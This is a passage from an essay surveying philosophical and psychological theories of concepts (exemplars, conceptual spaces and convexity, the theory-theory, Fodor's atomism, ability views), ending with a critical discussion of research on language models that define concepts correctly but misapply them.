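| 10 | A | 0.5 | 0.6065 |
| 6 | B | 3.5 | 0.0302 |
| 8 | B | 1.5 | 0.2231 |

The similarities add up to about 0.607 for A and 0.253 for B, so the chance of A is 0.607 ÷ 0.860, or about 0.71. A person who compared the item with the average of each category would choose B instead, because 9.5 is nearer to B's average of 7 than to A's average of 5. She would also assign the item at 10 to B, even though it is one of the cases she learned A from.

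The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who argued in 1987 for a universal law of generalisation, under which people's likelihood of treating two things alike falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them. The cognitive scientist Steven Frankland tested whether distances inside neural networks for vision could replace psychological distances. Across networks with different designs, training data and training objectives, people were less likely to judge two natural photographs alike the further apart the network placed them, and the decline roughly followed Shepard's law.

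Exemplar theory accounts for typicality without a prototype. A robin resembles many remembered birds, so its summed similarity to them is high, while a penguin resembles mainly other penguins. The theory also explains how people can classify atypical cases correctly, since remembering one penguin is enough to recognise another.

The theory has more trouble explaining how people share concepts, misapply them, and learn them from descriptions. An ornithologist and a four-year-old may remember none of the same birds, so it is unclear what concept they share. Someone who mistakes a bat at dusk for a bird will store it among her remembered birds, and the formula gives no basis for calling this a mistake. A reader who learns from a book that kiwis are flightless birds has no remembered kiwi to use for comparison, although she could perhaps use an imagined one.

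### Concepts as regions of a space

Nosofsky's formula treats things as points in a space, and Gärdenfors builds his theory around the space itself. Its axes, which he calls quality dimensions, are ways in which people can find things alike or different. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) lists temperature, time, hue and pitch as examples. Dimensions that belong together form a domain, as hue, saturation and brightness form the domain of colour. A property such as RED, ROUND or SWEET is a region in one domain. A full concept such as APPLE has a region in each of several domains, with weights for how much each domain matters and information about how properties in different domains are related, for instance that greener apples tend to be sourer.

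Researchers usually obtain such a space by asking people how dissimilar pairs of things are and having a computer place the things so that the distances between them fit the answers. Rosch and Mervis did this for five of their categories. The resulting dimensions were hard to interpret, but the items with the highest family resemblance scores lay nearest the centre, with correlations from 0.89 to 0.95.

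Gärdenfors's main claim is that natural concepts are convex regions. A region is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points, so that if x and y are in the region, tx + (1 − t)y is too, for every t from 0 to 1. If red is convex, for example, any shade between two red shades is also red. According to *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024), he bases the claim on experiments on how people divide up the colours and on the ease of learning convex regions. A child who has learned that two shades are red can safely extend the word to every shade between them. For concepts with vague edges, which assign each point a degree of membership, the claim becomes that any point between two others has at least the lower of their two degrees.

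Prototypes produce convex regions automatically if people assign each thing to the nearest one. Take two prototypes p and q and the ordinary straight-line distance. A point x is at least as close to p as to q when |x − p|² ≤ |x − q|². Multiplying out, the |x|² on each side cancels, which leaves

2x · (q − p) ≤ |q|² − |p|²

This condition is linear in x, so the points that meet it lie on one side of a flat boundary and form a convex set. With more prototypes, p's region is the set of points that meet such a condition for every other prototype. This region is an intersection of convex sets, so it is also convex. This division of the space is called a Voronoi tessellation. But the argument depends on the measure of distance. If distance from p counts double, p's region in a plane is a disc surrounded by q's region, which is therefore not convex.

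Category A in the worked example breaks the convexity rule. B's cases at 6 and 8 lie between A's cases at 0 and 10, so any convex region that includes both of A's cases also includes B's. Nosofsky's formula still makes A the more likely answer below about 2.9 and above about 9.1, and B the more likely answer in between. So exemplar theory allows concepts that Gärdenfors would not count as natural.

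People certainly have some concepts of this shape. An unpleasant bath is either too cold or too hot, with the pleasant ones in between. "Not red" is another example, since a line from one shade that isn't red to another can pass through red. Gärdenfors restricts his claim to natural concepts, which would make it empty if "natural" just meant "convex". The philosopher Corina Strößner offers a way to recognize natural concepts without relying on convexity, so the claim can be tested. Many languages have a word for a natural concept, and children learn it without much instruction. Gärdenfors hopes that convexity will also exclude contrived concepts such as the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue".

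The convex hull of a group of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. Taking the hull works much like taking the closure in a table of attributes. Both operations keep everything they start with, and repeating them adds nothing. The hull of A's two cases is the interval from 0 to 10, which includes B's cases, just as the closure of cherries and raw meat includes tomatoes. This similarity is one reason to think the geometric and symbolic accounts of concepts might belong together, as Goguen believed.

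### Convex regions in neural networks

A neural network's activations are also points in a space, so one can check whether its classes form convex regions there. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) did this for networks that process photographs, spoken digits, newsgroup posts, wrist-sensor recordings of movement, and microscope images of blood cells.

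For each class, such as platelets, they picked pairs of inputs that the network assigned to that class. They took the activations of both inputs at some layer, marked ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between them, and passed each point through the remaining layers. The score was the proportion of points that the network still assigned to the class. The activations of real inputs may lie on a curved surface, and a straight line between two of them would then leave it, so they also devised a score that follows the data. They linked every input to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest chain of links between two members of a class, and counted how many of the inputs along the chain belonged to the class.

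Every network scored well above what random labels would give on both measures, and scores generally rose when the researchers trained the networks further on those classes. The last layer's scores don't support Gärdenfors's view, because a network's final step divides the space with flat boundaries, which makes the regions convex whatever the network has learned. Earlier layers are more informative, because a network could build a class there out of many separate pieces, and these networks mostly didn't.

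Tětková and colleagues also tested whether classes that were more convex before the further training were easier to learn. They compared each class's convexity score with the proportion of its members that the network recognised afterwards. The correlation was 0.24 ± 0.06 when convexity was measured along straight lines and 0.22 ± 0.06 when it was measured along chains. They call the association strong, but it accounts for only about a twentieth of the variance in recognition between classes.

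The random labels are a weak baseline. Nearly any sensible grouping would be more convex, including perhaps "platelet or lymphocyte", which nobody would call a natural concept. A proper test of Gärdenfors's claim would compare the convexity of natural classes with that of coherent but unnatural ones. The networks were also small by present standards, and people had chosen the classes. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found a correlation in vision networks between how convex the regions are and how well the networks agree with people's behaviour.

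*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) applies Gärdenfors's idea to the features of DINO, a vision network that learned from images without labels. It proposes that a visual concept in DINO is a convex region built from a few landmark points, or archetypes, which serve as its prototypes. These prototypes are often extreme cases at the edge of the region, whereas Rosch's were typical cases in the middle.

### Similar in what respect?

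All these theories depend on similarity, and how similar two things are depends on which features one compares. Two people may be alike in height but very different in weight. Otsuka concludes that before measuring similarity, one must decide which dimensions are relevant and how much each counts.

In the worked example, lowering the sensitivity from 1 to 0.1 without moving the cases reduces the chance that the item at 9.5 belongs to A from 0.71 to 0.46, making B the better answer. Measuring the line in units ten times as large would have the same effect. Convexity also depends on the choice of dimension. Unpleasant baths fall into two separate stretches on the temperature dimension, but they form a single convex stretch on a dimension that measures how far a bath is from the ideal temperature. Evenly stretching or rotating a space preserves convexity, as Tětková and colleagues show, but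 folding it does not.

The weights may even change from one comparison to the next. In a 1977 example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. No arrangement of three points can reproduce this, since the distance from Jamaica to Russia can't be greater than the other two distances combined. Hampton therefore objects that spaces impose needlessly strict conditions on prototypes.

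Gärdenfors can reply that people's judgements of dissimilarity fix the dimensions, so the theorist doesn't have to choose them. This is a good answer for colours, where people compare what they see, but a weaker one for birds. People may judge a robin and a penguin to be alike partly because they know that both are birds, and in that case the concept explains the similarity rather than the reverse. Nosofsky's weights raise the same difficulty. Researchers usually estimate them from people's answers, so the weights show which dimensions people attended to but not why.

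## Concepts as parts of theories and as what stays the same under change

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that people may attend to some likenesses and ignore others because of what they believe about how things work. Any two things are alike in countless ways. A robin and a teapot, for example, both weigh less than one tonne, less than two tonnes, and so on. Murphy and Medin held that a person's theory of the things being compared determines which likenesses matter. A theory in this sense is a set of beliefs, often never put into words, that explains why things of a kind are as they are, usually by their causes. The view that concepts depend on such theories is called the theory-theory.

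*The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells Murphy and Medin's example of a man at a party who jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on. People conclude that he is drunk because that would explain what he did, although hardly anyone would list jumping into pools fully clothed as a feature of drunk people.

Explanations also hold some categories together. A sports car's engine explains its noise and speed, and its speed helps to explain its price, but no such explanation connects the things within 100 feet of the Eiffel Tower. In experiments that Murphy reviewed, people learned an invented category more easily when its attributes made sense together, such as "made in Norway", "heavily insulated", "drives on glaciers" and "has treads". People give causes more weight than effects. After reading about a patient whose cough came from a certain virus,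 they judged a patient with the same virus and a runny nose more similar to him than one with a cough from a different virus.

### Raccoons that look like skunks

The best-known evidence comes from stories about animals that the psychologist Frank Keil told children in the 1980s. In one story, an animal looked and behaved like a horse, but scientists found that it had the insides of a cow, and cows for parents and offspring. Five-year-olds said it was a horse, seven-year-olds were more likely to call it a cow, and adults were nearly certain it was a cow. In another story, doctors dyed a raccoon to look like a skunk and operated on it so that it smelled like one. Five-year-olds thought it had become a skunk, while nine-year-olds were nearly sure it was still a raccoon. Yet even the youngest children denied that an animal could be turned into a plant.

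Keil concluded that children begin with a simple theory of what makes an animal the kind it is, and add to it as they learn about birth, growth and insides. A prototype theorist could describe this change as older children giving more weight to an animal's parents and less to its stripes, but would still have to explain why the weights change that way.

The result is less secure than its fame suggests. Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, repeated the second experiment with fifteen seven-year-olds, fifteen ten-year-olds and fifteen adults. Like Keil, she gave an answer 1 point if the participant thought the thing had changed its kind, 2 for indecision and 3 if the participant thought it was still what it had been. The averages for participants' final answers were:

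| | Age 7 | Age 10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it now? (familiar animals and plants) | 1.02 | 1.35 | 1.78 |
| What will its offspring be? (the same animals and plants) | 1.48 | 1.73 | 2.27 |
| What is it now? (artefacts, such as a key made into a coin) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As Keil had found, the scores for animals and plants rise with age and those for artefacts don't. But even the adults leaned slightly towards saying that the raccoon was now a skunk. Asplin's interviewer followed a fixed script and did not know what the study was testing. Keil's interviewers did know, talked more freely and tended to spend longer on the animals, which may have led children to reconsider their answers. Asplin's groups were small, but the difference between the two sets of results is large enough to cast doubt on Keil's figures as a measure of what people say unprompted.

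Eight of her participants, four of them adults, consistently said that an altered animal had become the new kind but would have young of the old kind. They knew the relevant biology and still named the animal by its looks. Similarly, in *Similarity and Categorization*, Hampton described an animal that was born to two zebras but, because of a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of participants agreed that it was really a zebra.

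People may use two standards at once to judge whether something falls under a concept. Tobia (2017) tested reactions to Twin Earth, Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet where a chemically different liquid fills the rivers and passes for water. Philosophers usually say that this liquid is not water. Tobia found that ordinary people instead applied two opposing criteria, and that the context affected their answers. If this is right, one standard comes from a theory of hidden causes, and the other may come from appearance or behaviour.

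Asplin's study does support the theory-theory on a different point. In some of her stories, a hoatzin, a South American bird that none of the children knew, was altered to look like a goose. People judged it much as they judged the raccoon, and those who thought an altered raccoon would have raccoon babies also thought an altered hoatzin would have hoatzin babies. They could not have remembered this about hoatzins, so they must have applied a general rule that animals have young of their own kind. Neither a list of weighted attributes nor a store of remembered cases contains such a rule.

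### A pizza or a coin

In 1989 the psychologist Lance Rips tried to show that similarity does not determine which category an object belongs to. He asked people to imagine an object halfway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza they had seen. They judged it about equally similar to both but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because they knew that pizzas vary in size and the mint makes quarters to a standard size.

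Exemplar theory gives the wrong answer here. If the largest quarter is 1 inch across and the smallest pizza is 6 inches, the object is 3.5 inches. The remembered quarters all differ from it by about 2.5 inches and most of the remembered pizzas differ by much more, so with equal numbers of each, Nosofsky's formula makes "quarter" the more probable answer.

Rips also described a bird-like creature that came to look like an insect after an accident. People judged it more similar to an insect but slightly more likely to be a bird. Hampton objects that these cases are odd, because people knew only the first object's size, and Rips told them nothing about the creature's internal organs or genes. The questions also implied that each thing must belong wholly to one category or the other, which prototype theorists deny.

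Typicality mostly predicts membership in everyday categories, but Hampton found exceptions. People were less willing than typicality ratings predicted to accept things that only look like members, as whales look like fish, and more willing to accept things that are members only on a technicality. This held for animals, birds, fish and insects but not for artefacts such as furniture and vehicles, perhaps because people have heard of a scientific classification of animals and there is none for furniture.

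Hampton proposes widening the notion of similarity. A delicious mushroom and a deadly one may look alike, and a cook who knows a small mark that distinguishes them will give it great weight. Lungs and warm blood make a whale similar to other mammals, and a curious person can notice them without a theory of evolution. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks similarity means looking alike. But a whale also has fins and lives in the sea, and its internal likeness to a cow outweighs these only for someone who already believes that insides matter more, a belief that Murphy and Medin would call a theory.

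### If beliefs change, do concepts?

A modest version of the theory-theory is only that people use concepts to state their theories, which few would deny. The psychologist Susan Carey defended the ambitious version in 1985, that a concept's role in a theory makes it the concept it is. Others, including Keil, have called most concepts small theories in themselves.

The main objection to the ambitious versions is holism, the consequence that a concept depends on all the beliefs around it. Suppose someone learns that birds descend from dinosaurs. Her theory of birds has changed, so she no longer has the concept BIRD she had yesterday, and she doesn't share her new one with a neighbour who hasn't learned this. Since no two people have exactly the same beliefs about birds, hardly any two people would share the concept. Holism also makes it hard to describe a change of mind. Physicists once believed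 that atoms were indivisible and now reject this. If the concept ATOM changed along with the theory, the claim they now reject is not the one their predecessors believed.

Some theory-theorists, such as the developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff, accept the conclusion and think that young children may be partly incomprehensible to adults. Carey's experiments make this believable in some cases. Four-year-olds who were told that people have an organ called a spleen supposed that dogs and bees have one too, but those who were told that an animal has one rarely supposed that people do. They seemed to understand living things by comparison with humans, so they may have lacked the adult concept of life. But the argument applies equally to two ornithologists who disagree about one species of warbler, and they plainly understand each other.

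Another reply is that only a theory's central beliefs, such as those about the deepest causes, fix the concept. Learning about dinosaurs might then leave BIRD unchanged. The experiment with the coughing patients suggests that people treat deep causes as special. But scientific revolutions change exactly these central beliefs, as when biologists stopped explaining life by a vital force. Many people also have no belief about what makes a bird a bird, beyond a conviction that something inside it does. People can easily share this conviction, but they have the same one about fish, so it can't distinguish BIRD from FISH.

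Similar concepts may be enough for people to get along in practice, but a holist can't use similarity to explain how people share concepts without some other way of matching one person's concepts with another's. Two neighbours who agree that birds have feathers, lay eggs and mostly fly would have concepts similar enough for conversation. Fodor objects that judging similarity this way means counting the beliefs they share, and to share the belief that birds lay eggs they must already share the concept EGG. If their EGG concepts are also only similar, the same question arises about those.

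Concepts could match by having the same reference, since people with false beliefs about smallpox were still thinking about smallpox. Carey later adopted a two-factor theory, in which a concept's role changes with the theory while its reference stays the same. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions a similar account of communication, in which people need to share a referent and some of the relevant information. Appealing to reference is the best of the replies, but it concedes a good deal, because something outside the theory now keeps the concept the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory-theory's success in psychology doesn't depend on the ambitious version. Keil's and Rips's results show at most that people use theories when they sort things.

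### Concepts as laws

A list of attributes leaves out the connections that theories make between them. Otsuka divides accounts of concepts into four groups by their mathematics. Abstractionism covers definitions and their lattices, and the similarity approach covers prototypes, exemplars and distances. The functional approach, which he finds close in spirit to the theory-theory, defines a concept as a law relating attributes. The invariance approach defines it as whatever stays the same under certain changes. He associates the first two mainly with describing data and the last two with predicting what has not yet been observed.

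Lotze proposed the functional view in 1874, and the philosopher Ernst Cassirer developed it. Lotze wrote that a concept S is a function of its attributes, S = F(a, b, c, …), rather than their sum, S = a + b + c, because the attributes constrain each other. For example, the way an animal moves and the way it breathes have to fit together.

The equation x² + y² = 1 illustrates such a law. It describes a circle of radius 1, so if a point on the circle has x = 0.6, its y must be 0.8 or −0.8. Similarly, a law connecting many attributes describes a curved surface in a space with many dimensions. For instance, people's heights and weights are related, so the points representing actual people cluster around a curve and leave much of the plane empty.

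A straight line between two points on a curved surface can leave the surface. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are both on the unit circle, but the point halfway between them is its centre, which is not. The circle is therefore not convex, and by Gärdenfors's standard it would not be a natural concept in these dimensions. The set of face photographs is not convex either, since averaging two of them pixel by pixel gives a double exposure and not a third face. A defender of convexity can answer that the dimensions were badly chosen. If the points on the circle are described by their angle instead, they form a single interval from 0 to 360 degrees, which is convex.

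Functions can also unite things that look nothing alike. Otsuka's example is healthy food. A function that maps each food to its nutrients sends both kale and lentils to the region with few calories and a lot of fibre.

It is less clear that the functional view rules out Lotze's example of classing cherries under "red, juicy, edible thing". Any closed region of a space, however contrived, is the set of points where some smooth function equals zero, so requiring a function excludes almost nothing. To exclude this concept, the view must also require that the function express a real law about how the attributes depend on each other, and finding such laws is the work of the sciences.

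### What survives a change

Cassirer also proposed, in 1944, that to recognise something is to grasp how it could change while remaining what it is. The mathematics of this idea uses groups. A set of transformations is a group if it meets four conditions:

- Carrying out one transformation and then another always amounts to a transformation in the set.
- The set includes the transformation that does nothing.
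- For every transformation, the set includes one that undoes it.
- In a series of three, it makes no difference whether one first combines the first two or the last two.

Suppose a camera looks straight down at a cardboard triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), and someone turns the camera. In the picture, the triangle rotates by some angle θ, and each corner (x, y) moves to

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

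If a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4) is rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise about the origin, its corners move to (0, 0), (0, 3) and (−4, 0), but its sides still measure 3, 4 and 5. Rotations form a group, since one rotation followed by another is also a rotation, a rotation by zero changes nothing, and every rotation can be undone by rotating back. If φ(x) stands for the side lengths of a triangle x, then φ(g(x)) = φ(x) for every rotation g, and φ is said to be invariant. The direction of the longest side changes in step with the rotation, which is called equivariance. Someone who recognises a friend across a room uses both, since she can tell whose face it is whichever way it is turned, and can also see which way that is.

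The choice of group determines how general the concept is. If only rotations are allowed, the side lengths stay the same. If enlarging and shrinking are allowed as well, only the ratios of the sides stay the same, so the concept covers every triangle of that shape. If sliding the triangle and stretching it in any one direction are also allowed, any triangle can become any other, and the concept is just TRIANGLE. In these terms, being a raccoon was invariant under dyeing and surgery for Keil's nine-year-olds but not for his five-year-olds. This describes the difference between them but doesn't explain it. Someone still has to decide which changes matter, much as someone had to choose the columns of Wille's tables.

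Many ordinary changes don't form a group. Shaving a dog has no inverse, because long-haired and short-haired dogs come out the same. Otsuka suggests that changes of viewpoint arguably do form a group, but this is doubtful for flat images of solid things. A tin seen from the end and a ball both look like discs. If the viewer moves round to the side, the tin looks like a rectangle and the ball still looks like a disc, so no single function on images describes the move. The group acts on the solid objects, and a viewer has to work out their shapes before she can use the group.

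Both approaches were influential in machine learning for a time. The variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, is a network that compresses each image to a short list of numbers, adds a little random noise, and learns to rebuild the image from the result. The noise forces neighbouring points to give similar images, so a network trained on faces learns something like a smooth surface of faces, and moving along it can gradually remove a person's glasses. Designers built invariance into convolutional networks. These networks apply the same small pattern detectors all over an image and pool the results, so they can recognise a face wherever it appears.

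Researchers then hoped that networks would learn on their own to separate the ways in which things vary. Irina Higgins and colleagues called a representation disentangled if the group of transformations splits into independent parts, such as changes of hair length and changes of hair colour, and each part affects only its own share of the numbers in the representation. In 2019 other researchers proved that no method can find such representations from data without further assumptions. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, later became the leading image generators, though many still use a variational autoencoder to compress the images. Much of the search for meaningful parts moved to networks already trained for other purposes, but a theory of interpretability published in 2026 is again built on invariance.

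## Concepts as simple symbols or as abilities, and the view that there is no single kind

Two people with different theories of birds can share the concept BIRD if all that matters is what the concept refers to. Jerry Fodor built his theory, conceptual atomism, on this idea. In his view, most concepts that have a word of their own, such as BIRD and DOORKNOB, have no parts, so BIRD doesn't contain ANIMAL or WINGS. It is a symbol in the head, and it means birds because a law connects it with the property of being a bird, so that birds reliably bring it to mind. Only concepts that plainly correspond to phrases, such as BROWN COW, have parts.

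Fodor reached this view by elimination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* covers the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If other concepts help to give BIRD its meaning, they do so through a definition, a prototype or the inferences people draw about birds.
2. Hardly any concepts have definitions, and prototypes don't combine in the way that concepts do.
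3. If every inference counts, holism follows, and no two people share a concept.
4. If only some inferences count, there must be a principled way to tell them from ordinary beliefs about birds, and there isn't one.
5. So BIRD gets its meaning only from its connection with birds.

Fodor had once believed in definitions. In 1963 he and Jerrold Katz analyzed "bachelor" as "unmarried adult male". He changed his mind partly because of his own experiments. If "bachelor" contains a hidden "not", a sentence with "bachelor" in it should be as hard to understand as the same sentence with "not married" or "unmarried" instead. But people found the sentence with "bachelor" easier.

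The fourth premise comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that people can keep or give up any belief if they adjust enough of their others. Fodor's example was the philosopher George Berkeley, who thought chairs are mental. It would be strange to conclude that Berkeley lacked the concept CHAIR or MENTAL.

Still, most people are equally sure that "bachelors are unmarried" and that "the Earth has existed for more than five minutes", but feel that only the first is true because of what it means. The philosopher Georges Rey takes this as evidence that some inferences belong to a concept. Laurence and Margolis answer for the atomist that people have a firm and obvious-seeming belief about what it takes to be a bachelor. Since such beliefs can be more or less firm, this would also explain why people waver over whether cats are animals by definition. The answer is plausible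 and shows that atomism can accommodate these feelings, but it doesn't show that the fourth premise is true.

### Ignorance and error

Atomism easily explains how people can have a concept of something they know little about or are wrong about, as did those who thought smallpox was a divine punishment. Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment extends the point. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, where a compound called XYZ takes the place of H₂O. Each thinks there is water in his glass. Everything mental inside their heads is the same, but Oscar's thought is true only if his glass contains H₂O, and his twin's only if it contains XYZ. So something outside their heads must help determine what they are thinking about.

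Saul Kripke used a similar case about names. The only thing many people know about Kurt Gödel is that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man called Schmitt really discovered it, and Gödel killed him and took the credit. In Kripke's view, people who say "Gödel discovered incompleteness" would then be saying something false about Gödel, not something true about Schmitt. But Tobia's study of Twin Earth showed that not everyone shares these reactions.

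Twin Earth is also a problem for Fodor. Oscar and his twin do the same things when they are thirsty, so psychologists would want to explain their behaviour in the same way, but on an atomist's account they have different concepts. In 1987 Fodor proposed that they share a "narrow" content, a function that yields H₂O in Oscar's surroundings and XYZ in his twin's. He dropped this proposal in 1994, arguing that chemistry doesn't allow a liquid so much like water and that psychology need not cover impossible cases. This seems reasonable, and it doesn't affect the argument from error, because people really made the mistakes about smallpox.

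### Cows on dark nights

A symbol can't simply mean whatever reliably causes it. Suppose cows on dark nights set off someone's HORSE symbol as reliably as horses do. HORSE would then mean "horse or cow on a dark night", and she would be right to apply it to such a cow. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because adding an "or" to the meaning can turn any reliable error into a truth. Counting only what causes the symbol in good viewing conditions wouldn't explain why HORSE means the animal and not the pattern on the retina, because even in good light the pattern causes the symbol as surely as the horse does.

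Fodor's solution was that the error depends on the correct use, but the correct use doesn't depend on the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* states his theory of asymmetric dependence as three conditions. HORSE means horses if:

- it is a law that horses cause HORSE;
- anything else that causes HORSE does so only because horses do, and not the other way round;
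- this dependence holds at the time, rather than being a fact about how the symbol came to work.

Cows set off the concept HORSE only because people mistake them for horses. If horses no longer set it off, cows wouldn't either, but horses would still set it off if someone put up a street lamp and people stopped mistaking the cows for horses. The third condition addresses cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell only because they had first salivated at food, though that history doesn't make salivation a thought about food.

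Critics have found several kinds of case that the theory gets wrong, including jade. For a long time nobody could tell the two minerals called jade, jadeite and nephrite, apart. If jadeite had stopped triggering people's JADE symbol, nephrite would have stopped too, and vice versa. Because each link depends on the other, the theory implies that JADE can't mean jadeite alone or nephrite alone. It also implies that JADE can't mean both together, since the link between the symbol and jade in general would fail if either mineral's link did.

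Patterns on the retina are also a problem for Fodor's conditions. If horses triggered the symbol HORSE through only one visual pattern, the symbol would mean that pattern. Changing how horses look would break their link to the symbol but not the pattern's link, so the horses' link depends on the pattern's. In fact, horses trigger HORSE through many patterns, including sounds, and any of these can fail while the others keep working. No single link then supports all the others, so by Fodor's conditions the symbol has no meaning.

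An electrode in the brain could presumably also trigger the symbol HORSE, whether or not horses trigger it. Fodor can say that his second condition covers only things that actually cause the symbol, so the mere possibility of an electrode doesn't matter for people who have never had one. But it would be odd if brain surgery could make a patient lose the concept just by giving the symbol another cause.

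A deeper objection is that the theory may be circular. Fodor wanted to explain meaning without presupposing it. But cows set off HORSE only because horses do, and the obvious explanation is that HORSE means horses and the cow looks like a horse. Fodor needs only the dependence, not this explanation of it. Still, if there is no other explanation, he has explained meaning by something that depends on meaning.

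Co-extensive concepts, which apply to the same things, are also hard to tell apart by their causal links. Whatever is triangular is also trilateral (three-sided), so any law that connects triangular things with a symbol also connects trilateral things with it. In the discussion under the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan makes a similar point about cows and "undetached" parts of cows. Fodor replied that TRIANGULAR and TRILATERAL are different symbols, just as words with different spellings are different words. WATER and H₂O differ because only H₂O contains HYDROGEN. This separates the concepts, but it doesn't explain why a symbol set off by cows means cows rather than their parts.

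### Carburettors and doorknobs

Atomism seems to imply that people are born with the concept CARBURETTOR. Fodor himself drew this conclusion in 1975 and 1981. He thought people learn a concept by forming and testing a hypothesis about what it applies to. Someone who already has UNMARRIED and MAN can learn BACHELOR by testing the hypothesis that it applies to unmarried men. To learn RED this way, she would have to test the hypothesis that it applies to red things, which she can't frame without already having RED. So nobody can learn a concept that has no parts. If nearly all concepts expressed by a single word have no parts, then nearly all of them are innate, and experience only triggers them.

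Few people accepted this, and Fodor later saw a problem with it. If experience merely triggers concepts, it is a strange coincidence that experience of doorknobs triggers DOORKNOB. In 1998 he answered that to be a doorknob is just to be the sort of thing that minds like ours "lock to" after meeting typical doorknobs. On this view, people need an innate mechanism for acquiring DOORKNOB, but the concept itself need not be innate. In 2008 he denied that people learn any concepts, even complex ones. In his account, they learn a prototype from examples, and the brain then gets from the prototype to the concept by a process that psychology can't describe.

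Laurence and Margolis object that the 1998 answer explains what doorknobs are but not how anyone comes to have the concept. They suggest that a child notices what birds look and sound like and is disposed to count as birds only things with the same hidden nature. Together, these could connect the symbol with birds without being part of its meaning. This is recognisably learning, though the disposition may be innate. Their account also fits concepts that depend on culture better than Fodor's last account does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of PURGATORY, which people get from books and sermons. Someone who doesn't understand a sermon can hardly get the concept from it.

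Even if the problem of learning is resolved, one can still ask what a concept without parts is useful for. Fodor agreed that people have prototypes and that these explain much of how they sort things. He denied only that the prototype is part of the concept. This distinction may make little practical difference to psychologists, whose experiments will mostly be about the information attached to the symbol.

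### Having a concept as being able to use it

Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that show trees, fish or automobiles. If a reliable link to automobiles were enough for having the concept AUTOMOBILE, these pigeons would seem to have it. Philosophers who think of concepts as abilities, or as roles in reasoning, would ask what else a pigeon can do with the concept.

Christopher Peacocke identifies a concept by its possession condition, which states what a thinker must be able or inclined to do to have it. For example, to have the concept AND, a thinker must find it compelling to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". On this view, there can be concepts that nobody will ever have, because no thinker will ever meet their conditions. Robert Brandom also ties concepts to reasoning. He holds that a thermometer has no concept of heat because, although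 it responds reliably to heat, it infers nothing. He thinks that only creatures with a language have concepts and that animals have little more than the thermometer has.

That underrates some animals. Certain birds hide food in thousands of places and fetch the most perishable items first. Those that have stolen food before also move a hidden item if another bird was watching. This seems to be reasoning. Brandom would need to say which inferences a concept requires, and Fodor's fourth premise is that nobody can do this in a principled way. Specifying the inferences is easiest for AND, where two or three rules seem to be all there is to know, and much harder for BIRD.

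Requiring people to be able to sort things in order to have a concept also seems too strong. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet he could wonder whether a tree was one or the other, and that takes two concepts. Counting his readiness to ask a botanist as the relevant ability wouldn't distinguish the two concepts, because it is the same for both trees.

A student might be able to recite that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables but be unable to tell which poems are haikus. On the classical theory, he has the definition, so he must either misunderstand one of its parts, such as SYLLABLE, or count badly. An atomist would disregard the recital and ask whether a symbol in his head is connected to haikus by any route, perhaps through his teacher. On the ability view, he has the concept at best in part, because he can do one of the things that go with it but not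 another. This seems the most natural description.

### Defining without applying

Large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, sometimes behave like this student. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named the failure after fake villages that were only façades. They start with exams, which can test understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in only a few, regular ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get all her haikus wrong in the same way.

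An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each relevant piece of text as correct or incorrect, and f* is the right interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with f* on all of them must be f* itself. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on a keystone but disagrees with it on some other text.

The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy", and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could use it:

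| Task | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | about 28% (guessing would give 50%) |
| Produce an example | 40% |
| Edit something so that it is, or isn't, an example | 40% |

GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to complete a poem in it, and then recognised that its own words didn't rhyme. To measure such inconsistency, the researchers had models produce examples and non-examples, then asked them in a separate query to classify each one. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time.

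An online critique, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that plenty of students memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study tested no people for comparison. This gap is serious because, if people also fail in this way, a definition isn't a keystone and the failure isn't peculiar to models. Mancoridis and colleagues give only examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. They also tried a harder test that required some correct classifications as well as the definition, but models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions.

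Another objection in the critique is that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. The table above gives 28% for the first task because the published figure, 0.55, is doubled so that 1 means guessing. But the critique also halves the figures for the other two tasks, which the researchers had not doubled. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are much weaker than current ones, so the study is better evidence that the split can occur than of how common it is now.

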